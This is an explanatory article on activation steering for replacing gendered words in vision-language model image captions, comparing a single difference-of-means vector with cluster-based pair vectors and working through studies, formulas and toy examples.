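# Activation steering for gendered language in image captions: coarse and fine-grained control

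## Gendered words in machine captions and how steering works

Activation steering changes what a neural network writes by adding a vector to its internal state while it runs, leaving the trained weights as they are. One use is to replace gendered words in image captions, such as "man" or "girl", with neutral ones, such as "person" or "child". The captions come from vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text.

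One such model captioned a photo "A man riding a dirt bike on a beach". After steering, it wrote "A person riding a dirt bike on a beach". Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*. They steered three models in this way and counted how many gendered words became neutral.

The captions differ by only one word, and the first may well be correct. But someone who has only the caption cannot tell whether the model based "man" on the rider's appearance or on the motorcycle. If it was the motorcycle, the caption presents a stereotype as an observation, and captions produced this way will be wrong for women who ride dirt bikes. That matters most to people who use captions because they cannot see the photo. However, when the rider's gender is plain to see, "person" leaves out something true, and Lin, Li and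 colleagues (2025) argue in *BioPro* that a caption should then keep the gendered word.

### How a captioning model writes a sentence

A captioning model of this type has three parts. An image encoder turns the photo into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into a form that a language model can take as input. The language model then writes the caption. In LLaVA, the main model in Khayatan and colleagues' experiments, the encoder is CLIP (a network that learned to match images with text), the connector is a two-layer network, and the language model is Vicuna-1.5, with 7 billion parameters.

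Language models read and write text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The input is a sequence of visual tokens from the connector, followed by the tokens of the instruction and of any caption text the model has already written. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. If each word of the example is one token, the model chooses between "man" and "person" at the second step. The chosen word becomes part of the input for every later step, so an early "man" can make a later "his" more likely.

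Within each step, the sequence passes through a stack of layers. Every position in the sequence has a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents that position at a given layer. Each layer computes an update from the hidden states it receives, adds the update and passes the result on. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the latest position and compares it with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Writing h for the rescaled hidden state and w(t) for the stored vector of token t, the score of t is the dot product w(t)·h, and the probability of t is

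P(t) = exp(w(t)·h) / Σ exp(w(u)·h),

where the sum runs over all tokens u.

The relative probability of two candidate words therefore depends on the difference in their scores. Suppose "man" scores 12 and "person" scores 11. "Man" is then about 2.7 times as probable, and a model that always takes the most probable token will write it. A fairly small change to h would be enough to reverse the order.

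### The COCO captions

Much of the research on gender in captions uses the COCO dataset, which Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) describe in *Microsoft COCO Captions*. The collectors searched Flickr for pairs of objects drawn from 80 categories, and for various types of scene, to find photos of several objects in their natural surroundings. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote at least five captions for each image. The training set has 413,915 captions for 82,783 images, and the whole dataset has more than a million captions.

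The workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details and avoid giving people proper names. The rules did not mention gender, but workers often specified it. One sample caption begins "The man at bat readies to swing at the pitch" and later mentions an umpire without specifying a gender. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) counted over 200,000 words for people in the training captions and found that more than half were gendered. They also found that workers specified a gender when the image could not confirm it, such as by writing "man" for a snowboarder whose clothing hid any evidence of gender.

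COCO has no gender labels, so researchers have derived them from its captions. They usually label an image "man" if at least one of its captions contains that word and none contains "woman", and the reverse for "woman". They exclude images whose captions contain both words. This leaves about three times as many images labelled "man" as "woman". The labels reflect what the caption writers wrote, which may not match the gender of the person pictured. If a caption writer guessed "man" because the image shows a snowboard, a model that makes the same guess counts as correct.

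### History: gender from the scene, 2017–2018

Researchers measured gender bias in models that label images before anyone had tested captions in the same way. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied one model that listed the objects in COCO images and another that named the activity in a photo and who was performing it. For each activity or object, the researchers compared the share of cases involving a woman or a man in the training data with the share in the model's predictions. Women were the cooks in about 66% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the predictions. The researchers called this bias amplification, because the model had exaggerated an imbalance already in its data. The average increase across all COCO objects was much smaller, at 3.6 percentage points, but it was about 8 points for objects whose training images already leaned heavily towards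 one gender.

Burns and colleagues studied this question in image captions. Their baseline was an older captioning model, which they trained further on COCO images with the derived labels. It named the wrong gender for 34% of the images of women and 4% of the images of men. Some of these errors came from associating motorcycles with men. Among captions that mentioned both a person and a motorcycle, 81% of the model's used a male word, compared with 40% of the human ones. The researchers also covered small regions of each image in turn and measured how far the probability of the gendered word fell. The region that caused the largest drop was on the person in only about 43% of cases, compared with 21% for a randomly chosen point.

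The researchers retrained the model with two added penalties. The first masked people out of training images and penalised any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman". The second encouraged confident choices when the person was visible. Errors on women fell from 34% to 13%, partly because the model used gendered words less often. The share of women it described without any gendered word rose from about 20% to 30%. A standard score for caption quality dropped slightly, and the researchers suggested that neutral words may lower the score when the human captions are gendered. The same problem affects any evaluation that compares steered captions with COCO's originals.

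### What studies of current models find

The old error has almost disappeared on clear photos. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, ran six recent models on 2,130 COCO photos of one person each, half men and half women. The error rates for the two groups differed by 1.7 percentage points in one model and by less than one point in the other five. But Xiang and colleagues counted a caption with no gendered word as correct, so their figures measure wrong guesses, not how often a model writes "man" where "person" would do.

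The same models showed much larger gender gaps on a different task. When Xiang and colleagues showed them a photo of two people and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" after a phrase such as "The doctor and", one model's error rate was 45 points higher for women and another's was 36 points higher for men. In a related pronoun test, adding eight examples to the prompt, all showing women, changed one model's error rate from 27.5 points higher for women to 27.2 points higher for men. A good result on captions is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do on other tasks. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models and found less favourable results than the COCO figures would suggest. The models reproduced real-world gender imbalances between occupations and tended to link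 negative character traits with men.

Captioning is harder when a photo hides the person's gender. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated images of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, 60 images for each, and had four models describe what the person was doing. Two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 used neutral words in almost every answer, but a version of LLaVA used male words for 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners. For hairdressers, it used female words more often than male ones. In an example from Lin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 also describes a skateboarder of unclear gender as "a young man".

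Marin-Llobet and colleagues then asked the models to guess male or female in one word. All four called the hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of the images, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women. So three of the models use neutral wording when the question allows it, but still default to male when the prompt forces a choice. For captions, these results suggest that the need for steering varies a good deal between models. The need is clear for LLaVA and much less clear for the newer models when they describe an ambiguous figure freely. All of this evidence comes from open models, most of them fairly small, so it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

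### Concepts as directions

Steering depends on the assumption that a concept can correspond to a direction in a model's hidden states. Gender is the standard example. In early language models, researchers found that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Adding a single vector would therefore move "king" close to "queen" and "man" close to "woman".

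This may not generalise as far as the example suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on the original test but under 30% on a larger one. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features correspond to directions, from a weak version, in which some do. They also argue that any claim of this kind holds only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. The best-known theoretical results apply only to the last layer, so they don't guarantee that steering will work in the middle of the network.

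Steering also requires that adding a vector in a concept's direction changes the output, not just that the concept can be read off along that direction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced a simple way to try this on text models. The method runs the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of hidden states from the other, and adds the difference during a later run. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, which makes the vector less noisy, and added the vector at every position after the prompt.

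### The steering formula

The operation itself is one addition. If h is the hidden state at the chosen layer, s the steering vector and α the steering strength, the new hidden state is

h' = h + αs.

The next layer receives h' in place of h, and the rest of the computation runs as usual. With α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α shifts the hidden state in the opposite direction. Khayatan and colleagues use α = 1 by default. In coarse steering, s is the difference between two averages of hidden states.

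At the last layer it is possible to write down the effect on the next word, if one ignores the rescaling before the scores. The lead of "person" over "man" becomes

(w(person) − w(man))·h + α (w(person) − w(man))·s.

In the invented example above, the first term is −1. If the dot product in the second term is 2, then α = 0.5 produces a tie and α = 1 puts "person" ahead by one point. The same arithmetic applies to every other pair of tokens. The gap between the scores of "red" and "blue" stays the same only if s is at right angles to the difference between their stored vectors, which the formula does not ensure. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the later layers transform it along with everything else, and the effect on the scores can only be found by experiment.

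Marin-Llobet and colleagues derived a female direction from images of visibly female and visibly male people and added it to the visual tokens of ambiguous images in the middle layers of Qwen2-VL. As they increased the strength, the share of one-word guesses that were female rose from about 22% to 100%. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect, so the size of the disturbance alone did not explain the change. In LLaVA, the share reached about 97% at a moderate strength, but larger values damaged the model's output. The experiment shows that a gender direction can control what a vision-language model writes, but it covered 30 images for each of three occupations and replaced one default gender with another instead of producing neutral captions.

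Some features are not linear in this sense. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that two language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and do the same with the months. No single vector can represent "one day later" on a circle, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Khayatan and colleagues cite this result as a limit on their own method. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for current language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well, including gender.

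The classic gender vector points from male to female. Even a good one is not enough to determine how to reach a neutral word, because "person" need not lie along it. If "person" lay halfway between "man" and "woman", the step from "man" to "person" would be the exact opposite of the step from "woman" to "person", and their average would be zero. If "person" lies off to one side, the two steps share a component, and a single vector can move both words toward "person".

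## Coarse steering with one vector for all captions

Coarse steering estimates one shift from gendered to neutral words and applies it to every caption. The estimate is a difference between two averages. Let b₁, …, b_N be hidden states from captions that contain a neutral word, and a₁, …, a_M hidden states from captions that contain a gendered word, all taken at the same layer. The steering vector is

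s = (1/N) Σ bᵢ − (1/M) Σ aᵢ.

Khayatan and colleagues add this vector at the same layer for every image, whether the caption is about a man, a girl or a bowl of fruit. Other researchers call s a difference-of-means vector.

The second average is there because hidden states typically lie away from zero in a consistent direction, according to *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023). Every hidden state already includes this offset, so adding the neutral average alone would add it a second time. Subtracting the gendered average cancels the offset, along with anything else the two sets share equally.

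There is also a theoretical argument for using averages. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which adding one constant vector turns the hidden state of every unwanted response into that of the wanted one. The mean difference then recovers this vector, while other common methods often miss it. For example, principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, which may have little to do with the desired change. If the right vector varies between examples, the average still has a smaller total squared distance to the individual vectors than any other choice, but it may fit many of them poorly.

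### The procedure

With access to a model's hidden states, a reader could build and apply the vector as follows.

1. Choose a layer. For LLaVA's captions, Khayatan and colleagues used layer 20 of 32.
2. Run the unsteered model on a set of COCO training images and save its captions.
3. Sort the images with two word lists. The gendered list is "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "gentleman", "lady", "male" and "female". The neutral list is "person", "individual", "child", "kid", "children", "youth", "adult" and "human". Keep an image only if the human caption and the model's caption both contain a word from the same list.
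4. For each remaining image, save a hidden state at the chosen layer. The researchers' general method takes it at a word of interest in the caption, which here would be the gendered or neutral word.
5. Average the hidden states in each set and subtract the gendered average from the neutral one.
6. When captioning a new image, add the result at the same layer. Khayatan and colleagues add it at every position, including the visual tokens.

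In a toy example with two numbers per hidden state, if the neutral average is (3, 2) and the gendered average is (1, 4), then s = (2, −2). Adding s to a new hidden state of (1, 3) gives (3, 1). In LLaVA, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, but the calculation is the same. Most of the computation goes into running the model on the training images.

A caption such as "a man and a child" fits both lists, so anyone repeating the procedure has to decide whether to drop it. The filter in step 3 also removes a larger share of the neutral samples than of the gendered ones. In the subset of COCO that the researchers used, the human captions contained a gendered word for 685 images and a neutral word for 954. Khayatan and colleagues report that 420 gendered and 198 neutral samples remained for LLaVA. The model therefore matched the human choice of a gendered word in about 61% of cases, but of a neutral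 word in only about 21%. The neutral average uses fewer examples, all from images where LLaVA already used a neutral word, and these may not be typical of the images that need steering. The imbalance was similar for the other two models, with 534 gendered and 285 neutral samples for Qwen2-VL, and 446 and 227 for Idefics2.

### Steering the style of captions

Khayatan and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that one vector can change whole captions, though on a different task. They steered LLaVA to mention places, colours or sentiments more often. COCO has no style labels, so they assigned styles by keyword. A caption with "beach" or "museum" counted as mentioning a place, and one with "red" counted as mentioning a colour.

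"Mentions a place" has no obvious opposite, so the researchers used a common solution and subtracted the average of random samples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a similar method that uses the average of the full dataset when there are no matched counterexamples. The gender vector doesn't need this because the neutral and gendered captions provide two contrasting sets.

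The table shows how many captions of each style LLaVA produced on a sample of 3,000 COCO images.

| Steering vector | Places | Colours | Sentiments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 430 | 1,309 | 2 |
| Places | 796 | 1,077 | 1 |
| Colours | 488 | 2,561 | 1 |
| Sentiments | 393 | 1,040 | 48 |

Each vector made its own style more common in the captions. The colour vector had the largest absolute effect, raising the share of captions that mention a colour from 44% to 85%. The sentiment vector increased the number of captions that mention a sentiment 24-fold, but they still made up less than 2% of the total.

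The vectors also affected the other styles. The place vector reduced the number of captions that mentioned a colour by 18%, and the sentiment vector reduced it by 21%. This may be because COCO-style captions are short, so a new detail tends to replace an old one. In one of the researchers' examples, a woman looks at her phone "while holding a glass". Steering towards places replaces that phrase with "in a crowded area". In another, steering towards sentiments adds that a couple on a couch are smiling but drops the detail that they are elderly.

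Keyword counts do not measure whether the added details are correct. A caption counts as a success even if it calls a blue sign red or mentions an orange on a plate. The results therefore show only that a single vector can reliably change which words appear in a caption. Removing gendered words is a stricter test in one respect, because the model must replace one word and keep everything else.

### Effects on answers that should not change

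Question answering shows more clearly how selective a single vector is, because the answers are short and easy to check. Khayatan and colleagues built vectors to replace one answer with another on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about images. They again applied each vector to every question, regardless of the model's original answer.

A vector from "yes" to "no" changed 828 answers. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 90.8% to 69.0%, as expected when correct "yes" answers become "no". Accuracy fell by only about two points on number questions and about two points on the remaining questions.

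The vector from "white" to "black" was less selective. The number of "white" answers fell by 98, but the number of "black" answers rose by 441, so most of the new "black" answers must have replaced something other than "white". Accuracy stayed almost the same on yes/no and number questions. It dropped from 71.1% to 58.4% on the remaining questions, which include those about colours and objects, so the vector greatly reduced accuracy on questions that "black" could plausibly answer.

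Steering towards a whole type of answer also had uneven results. Yes/no answers rose from 366 to 557 and numbers from 122 to 201, but the remaining type rose only from 494 to 501. That type covers everything from colours to objects, so its average may not represent any particular kind of answer.

In a preprint of the same work, Khayatan and colleagues acknowledge that steering from "yes" to "no" should ideally affect only questions the model first answered "yes", and that their method often achieves this, but not perfectly. Steering captions carries the same risk, because a vector towards "person" could raise that word's score where the model would have written "dog" or "skier". Counting gendered words would not detect this error.

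### Which layer and how many samples

Khayatan and colleagues tested several layers and steered at the one that worked best on validation data. For LLaVA, they used layer 20 for COCO captions and the last layer for VQAv2 answers. On VQAv2, they steered Qwen2-VL at layer 23 and Idefics2 at layer 25.

Their detailed layer results are for two answer changes in LLaVA, from "yes" to "no" and from "1" to "3". Steering changed more answers at deeper layers, and in the last few layers it barely affected accuracy on other types of question. Plots of the hidden states suggest this is because the states for "yes" and "no" overlap in the early layers but are almost separate in the later ones. Where they overlap, the difference between their averages is small compared with the spread within each group.

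This does not explain why captions worked best at layer 20 instead of the last layer. One possible reason is that a vector added at the last layer changes each token's score by the same amount in every context, apart from the rescaling. That may be fine for a one-word answer, but in a caption, "person" would get the same increase after "riding a" as after the opening "A". A vector added at layer 20 still passes through 12 more layers, which can combine it with the rest of the sentence.

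A vector computed from about 50 samples was enough to change answers, and the effect levelled off after about 500. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so going from 50 to 500 reduces it by a factor of about 3.2. Beyond 500 samples, the remaining error is probably too small to matter.

These figures come from the same two answer changes, so they are only a rough guide for captions. Hidden states may vary more for words in full sentences than for one-word answers, and if so, the averages would need more samples to stabilize. LLaVA's 198 neutral samples fall between the two figures, which suggests that the gender vector is usable but might improve somewhat with more data.

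### What the average also captures

More samples reduce random error, but they don't remove a consistent difference between the two sets. Suppose, as a simplification, that each hidden state is the sum of one part for the word and another for the scene. Then

s = (difference due to the words) + (difference due to the scenes).

The second term disappears only if the scenes are the same on average. If 30% of the gendered captions and 10% of the neutral ones describe snow, s includes −0.2 times the direction for snow. Steering with s then moves every caption slightly away from snow, including captions of ski slopes. Collecting ten times as many samples from the same sources would not remove this component.

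Age is a likely problem for the gender vector. Four of the eight neutral words ("child", "kid", "children" and "youth") refer to young people, but only two of the gendered words do. If the captions follow the same pattern, the neutral set contains more children, and s points partly from adults to children. How much this matters depends on how often each word occurs, and "person" may well outnumber the rest. The vector may also carry some of the difference between a clear view and a poor one, because people probably write "person" more often when a figure is far away or hidden by clothing.

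Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tested this effect directly in text-only language models in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single topic. To get each steering vector, they subtracted the average of all classes from the average for the target concept. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the unwanted topic (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, out of a maximum of 2.

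Removing the topic direction from the skewed vector brought the score back to 0.583, which is good evidence that the topic caused the loss. The skew was much stronger than one would expect between two sets of COCO captions, so the 46% drop is not an estimate of the harm in captioning. The experiment does show that averaging doesn't protect against a skew in topic.

A similar problem can arise when researchers build a vector from a model's correct and incorrect answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which the model labels statements. If most of the errors involve one label, the correct and incorrect sets also differ in their labels. The vector then captures a preference for a label, and can change the model's answers without improving its reasoning. One remedy is to balance both sets by label. The equivalent for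 captions would be to sample the neutral and gendered sets so that ages, activities and scenes occur equally often in each.

Matched examples are a more direct solution. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares alternatives for the same input when they are available, which reduces the influence of unrelated content, and otherwise uses the difference between class averages. For captions, this could mean giving the model the same photo twice, once with "man" in the caption and once with "person", and subtracting one set of hidden states from the other. Lin and colleagues do something similar with generated pairs of images that differ only in the person's gender.

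Without matched data, it may be possible to clean the vector afterwards. Xenos and colleagues keep only the directions in which the target concept varies more than the other concepts do. On the skewed data, this scored 0.543 without any topic labels. In their main comparison, the full method scored 75% to 151% higher than a plain difference of means on the same benchmark. However, it needs examples of several other concepts, and the gender vector is built from only two sets of captions.

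### Using a gender vector on a different dataset

A vector can work well on the data it came from but fail on new data, as Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) found with gender vectors in text-only language models in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. They gave eight models sentences written by ChatGPT and asked which gender each sentence described. A sentence's bias score was the probability of a female answer minus the probability of a male one. They used these scores to build a vector between male and female, weighting sentences with higher bias more heavily and measuring each hidden state relative to the average of the neutral sentences.

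Their intervention differs from coarse steering in how much it adds. It first measures how far the hidden state h extends along the gender vector v, a quantity called its projection, and then scales the change accordingly:

h' = h + λ · proj_v(h).

Setting λ = −1 removes the gender component from the input. The correction is larger for more strongly gendered inputs and zero for those with no gender component.

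On held-out sentences of the same kind, the method reduced bias in all eight models. The researchers also tried a plain difference of means with the same intervention, which did about as well in two models and worse in the other six. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the typical size of the bias fell from 0.65 to 0.60 with the plain vector and to 0.32 with the weighted one. In Ministral-8B, the plain vector did slightly better, reducing the bias to 0.05, compared with 0.07 for the weighted one.

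Cyberey and colleagues then applied the vector for Qwen-1.8B to a new task, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with a male, female or neutral pronoun. The projections still correlated with the model's bias, at 0.82. But most of them were above zero, which indicates "female", even for sentences where the model favoured male pronouns. The method therefore corrected those sentences too little. Increasing the strength to λ = −1.5 did not reduce the bias.

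The researchers solved this by moving the zero point. They averaged the hidden states of a third of the new examples and subtracted this average from the inputs, leaving the vector unchanged. At the same strength of −1.5, more sentences then had a bias close to zero. At −2, the biases roughly reversed, as expected if the intervention overshoots. The direction therefore still worked on the new task once the neutral point was reset. The researchers showed this in only one small model and presented the results as plots, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

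A shifted zero point can change whether the correction in coarse steering is large enough, even though coarse steering adds the same s wherever the hidden state lies. In the earlier invented example, a shift of 2 points towards "person" overturns a 1-point lead for "man", but it would not overturn a 3-point lead on photos from another source. Anyone using a COCO vector on other photos should therefore recheck its strength.

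### One shift for different words

Even with balanced data and a suitable strength, coarse steering makes the same change to every caption. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, call this mean steering and argue that it works poorly when the right change depends on the input. In their main example, which concerns safety, a model should refuse to help with a crime but suggest talking to an expert when someone asks for financial advice. Averaging the two changes may produce neither response properly.

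Gendered words have a milder form of this problem, since "man" should become "person" but "boy" should become "child". In two examples from Khayatan and colleagues, coarse steering changed "a man in a red jacket" to "a skier in a red jacket" but left "a boy in pajamas" unchanged.

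## Fine-grained steering between pairs of concepts

Fine-grained steering uses several shift vectors instead of one. Khayatan and colleagues divide the gendered hidden states into a few groups, do the same with the neutral ones, and compute a vector from each gendered group to the most similar neutral group. A caption about a boy with a video game can then receive a different correction from one about a man on a ski slope. The method uses the same captions as coarse steering and requires no training.

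### The procedure

The word lists, the filter on captions and the layer are the same as before. The remaining steps are these.

1. Save the hidden states of the gendered and neutral captions as two sets.
2. Cluster the hidden states with k-means, using k = 5. The centre of each cluster is a concept.
3. Compare each gendered concept uᵢ with every neutral concept and keep the one with the highest cosine similarity, uⱼ.
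4. Subtract one from the other to get the steering vector, sᵢⱼ = uⱼ − uᵢ.
5. When captioning a new image, add αsᵢⱼ to the hidden state. This step needs a rule for choosing among the vectors, which in Khayatan and colleagues' method depends on the kind of token being generated.

K-means starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the states assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each concept is therefore an average, like the two in coarse steering, but over a smaller and more uniform group of states. If k = 5 applies to each set separately, as the notation suggests, LLaVA's gendered concepts are each computed from 84 samples on average, and its neutral concepts from about 40.

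The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It compares directions and ignores lengths. Step 3 allows several gendered concepts to share a neutral match, so five gendered concepts might lead to only one or two neutral ones. Khayatan and colleagues observed this kind of convergence when they matched the concepts of a model before and after further training. For part of that analysis they required a one-to-one matching instead, but their gender vectors use the simpler rule.

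### What a concept represents

A cluster centre is a list of numbers, so it needs interpretation. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, interpret each concept through words and the images whose hidden states activate it most strongly. With k-means, an image has activation 1 for its own cluster and 0 for all others, so the activations don't rank the images within a cluster. The natural choice is to use the images closest to the centre.

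To get the words, the researchers treat the concept as a hidden state at the last layer and score every token in the vocabulary as the model would. They keep the 15 highest-scoring tokens and discard any that are not English words of at least three letters, along with common words such as "the".

In a captioning model called DePALM, the word "dog" has separate concepts for hot dogs, black dogs, long-haired dogs, running dogs and dogs in a herd. Khayatan and colleagues found separate concepts for "person" in LLaVA. One decoded to "player" and "tennis", another to "mountain", "winter" and "ski", another to "cow" and "horse", and a fourth to "adult", "youth" and "figure". The hidden state at "person" therefore seems to carry a good deal of information about the scene, and the clusters largely reflect that information. If gendered captions cluster in the same way, a typical gendered concept would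 be something like "men and women who are skiing", and its closest neutral concept would be "people who are skiing".

These interpretations are approximate. When Parekh and colleagues tested this framework on LLaVA, two k-means concepts for the same word shared 38% to 55% of their decoded words on average, depending on the word. A method that describes each hidden state as a mixture of concepts, instead of assigning it to one, reduced the overlap to 9% to 17%. Khayatan and colleagues still chose k-means because it is simple and makes it easy to add and subtract concepts. When they displayed the words for "bus", they left out those that many of the concepts shared.

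How well the decoded words describe a concept's images also depends on the layer. In DePALM, they did no better than random words in the early layers and improved noticeably between about layers 20 and 25 of 32. Steering in LLaVA happens at layer 20, so the decoded words may be a fairly weak guide there too, although LLaVA is a different model.

A concept can also mix several things. Parekh and colleagues labelled 160 test images by hand and checked which ones strongly activated each of four "dog" concepts. All of the images that activated the hot dog concept showed hot dogs, but only half of those that activated the bulldog concept showed bulldogs, and some of the others showed toy dogs. These concepts came from the mixture method, but k-means can produce mixed concepts too. A steering vector computed from a mixed concept changes everything in the mixture in the same way.

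### Where each vector leads

The case for pair vectors follows from some simple algebra. Let ḡ be the average of the gendered hidden states and n̄ the average of the neutral ones, so that the coarse vector is n̄ − ḡ. At α = 1, coarse steering moves a gendered concept to

uᵢ + (n̄ − ḡ) = n̄ + (uᵢ − ḡ).

Steering moves the concept to the neutral average plus the concept's original offset from the gendered average. This works if the offset contains only the scene, such as skiing, which the caption should still mention. But if the concept is more strongly gendered than average, the offset also contains the extra gender, which remains after steering.

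The pair vector moves the same concept to

uᵢ + (uⱼ − uᵢ) = uⱼ.

At α = 1, the concept moves exactly onto its neutral match, however strongly gendered it originally was. It also takes on the match's scene, so the result is only as good as the match. Other values of α move the concept proportionally along the line between the two, so α = 0.5 moves it halfway.

A hidden state is rarely at the centre of its cluster. If it is uᵢ + e, where uᵢ is the centre and e is whatever distinguishes this photo from the rest of the cluster, pair steering moves it to uⱼ + e. This preserves details of the photo, such as the colour of a jacket, but also any gender information in e. The pair vector therefore guarantees a neutral position for the concept, but individual captions in its cluster may still be gendered.

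The two kinds of vector are closely related. Let pᵢ be the share of gendered samples in concept i, qⱼ the share of neutral samples in concept j, and rⱼ the total share of the gendered concepts that have j as their match. Writing m(i) for the match of concept i, the coarse vector is

n̄ − ḡ = Σ pᵢ (u_m(i) − uᵢ) + Σ (qⱼ − rⱼ) uⱼ.

The first sum is the average of the pair vectors. The second is an unwanted shift that appears when the neutral set has a different mix of scenes from the gendered one. Coarse steering gives the same result as pair steering if all the pair vectors are equal and the second sum is zero. This corresponds to the ideal case of a constant difference in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*.

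### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first measures gender, and the model writes a gendered word whenever this number is above 2. The second measures the scene, with 0 for indoors and 6 for a ski slope. Two equally common gendered concepts are at (3, 0) and (6, 6). The neutral concepts are at (1, 0), with 80% of the neutral samples, and (1, 6), with 20%.

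Subtracting the gendered average, (4.5, 3), from the neutral average, (1, 1.2), gives the coarse vector (−3.5, −1.8). For the pair vectors, each gendered concept is paired with the neutral concept that has the higher cosine similarity to it. The gendered concept (3, 0) has a similarity of 1 with the indoor concept, (1, 0), and 0.16 with the ski slope concept, (1, 6), so it is paired with the indoor concept. The gendered concept (6, 6) has similarities of 0.71 and 0.81 with the same two concepts, so it is paired with the ski slope. Subtracting each gendered concept from its neutral match gives the pair vectors (−2, 0) and (−5, 0).

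| Gendered concept | After coarse steering | After pair steering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Indoors, (3, 0) | (−0.5, −1.8) | (1, 0) |
| Ski slope, (6, 6) | (2.5, 4.2) | (1, 6) |

Coarse steering leaves the ski slope concept gendered, at 2.5, and moves its scene almost a third of the way indoors. It also pushes the indoor concept further than necessary on both axes. Pair steering makes both concepts neutral and leaves both scenes unchanged.

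The two obvious repairs to the coarse vector each fix only one of its problems. Raising α to 1.2 lowers the ski slope concept to 1.8 on the gender axis, which is low enough for a neutral word, but its scene value falls to 3.84. Balancing the neutral set so that half its samples show ski slopes changes the vector to (−3.5, 0), which leaves the scene values unchanged. However, the ski slope concept still ends at 2.5 on the gender axis, because it needs a correction of more than 4.

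A related test can show in advance whether one vector is likely to work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines 36 datasets of model behaviours and projects the hidden states onto the line between the averages of the two sets. Steering works better when the sets are clearly separate along this line than when they overlap. In the example, the dot products with the coarse vector are −10.5 and −31.8 for the gendered concepts, and −3.5 and −14.3 for the neutral ones. The sets overlap because the neutral ski slope concept (−14.3) has a lower value than the gendered indoor one (−10.5). The same check on a captioning model's real hidden states would take little computation.

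The example favours pair steering because each gendered concept has a neutral match in exactly the same scene. Real concepts will not match so exactly. Pair vectors converted more gendered terms than the coarse vector in all three models that Khayatan and colleagues tested, but the margins differed greatly.

### When the match adds a role or an age

The closest neutral concept may differ from the gendered one in more than gender. In one of Khayatan and colleagues' examples, fine-grained steering replaces "man" with "skier" instead of "person". They present this as an advantage, because a fixed substitution of "person" for "man" would ignore the context. "Skier" is not on their list of neutral words, so the neutral set contains it only by accident. The matching concept probably averages over people who are skiing, so moving towards it would raise the scores of all words that suit a ski slope.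 But the coarse vector also produced "skier" for this photo, so the example doesn't show what the pairs contribute.

"Skier" is accurate if the photo shows someone skiing. A less clear example is a photo of a woman lying on the floor next to a tennis racket, whom the caption calls "a tennis player" after fine-grained steering. This term is gender-neutral and may be correct, but it is a role inferred from a nearby object, much as an older model's "man" was inferred from a motorcycle, and the photo may not support it.

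Age can change in the same way. Having children in the neutral set helps when "boy" should become "child", but adults may also be matched with children. Suppose a third number measures age, with 2 for adults and 0 for children, and a concept for men playing video games is at (3, 5, 2). The only neutral concepts are children playing video games, at (1, 5, 0), and adults outdoors, at (1, 0, 2). The cosine similarities are 0.89 and 0.51, so the men are matched with the children. The steering vector is (−2, 0, −2), which changes age from adult to child along with reducing gender. A caption could then describe a man as a child, and this would be scored as a success if the evaluation only counted gendered words.

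### When there is no good match

The matching rule always returns a neutral concept, even if none is suitable. This is a particular risk for LLaVA because its neutral set is small and leaves out every photo that the model captioned with a gendered word alone. If the model almost always writes "man" for formal portraits, for example, there may be no neutral portraits to match with. The vector for that concept would then mostly represent a difference in scene. One safeguard would be to set a minimum similarity and use the coarse vector, or none at all, for concepts whose best match falls below it.

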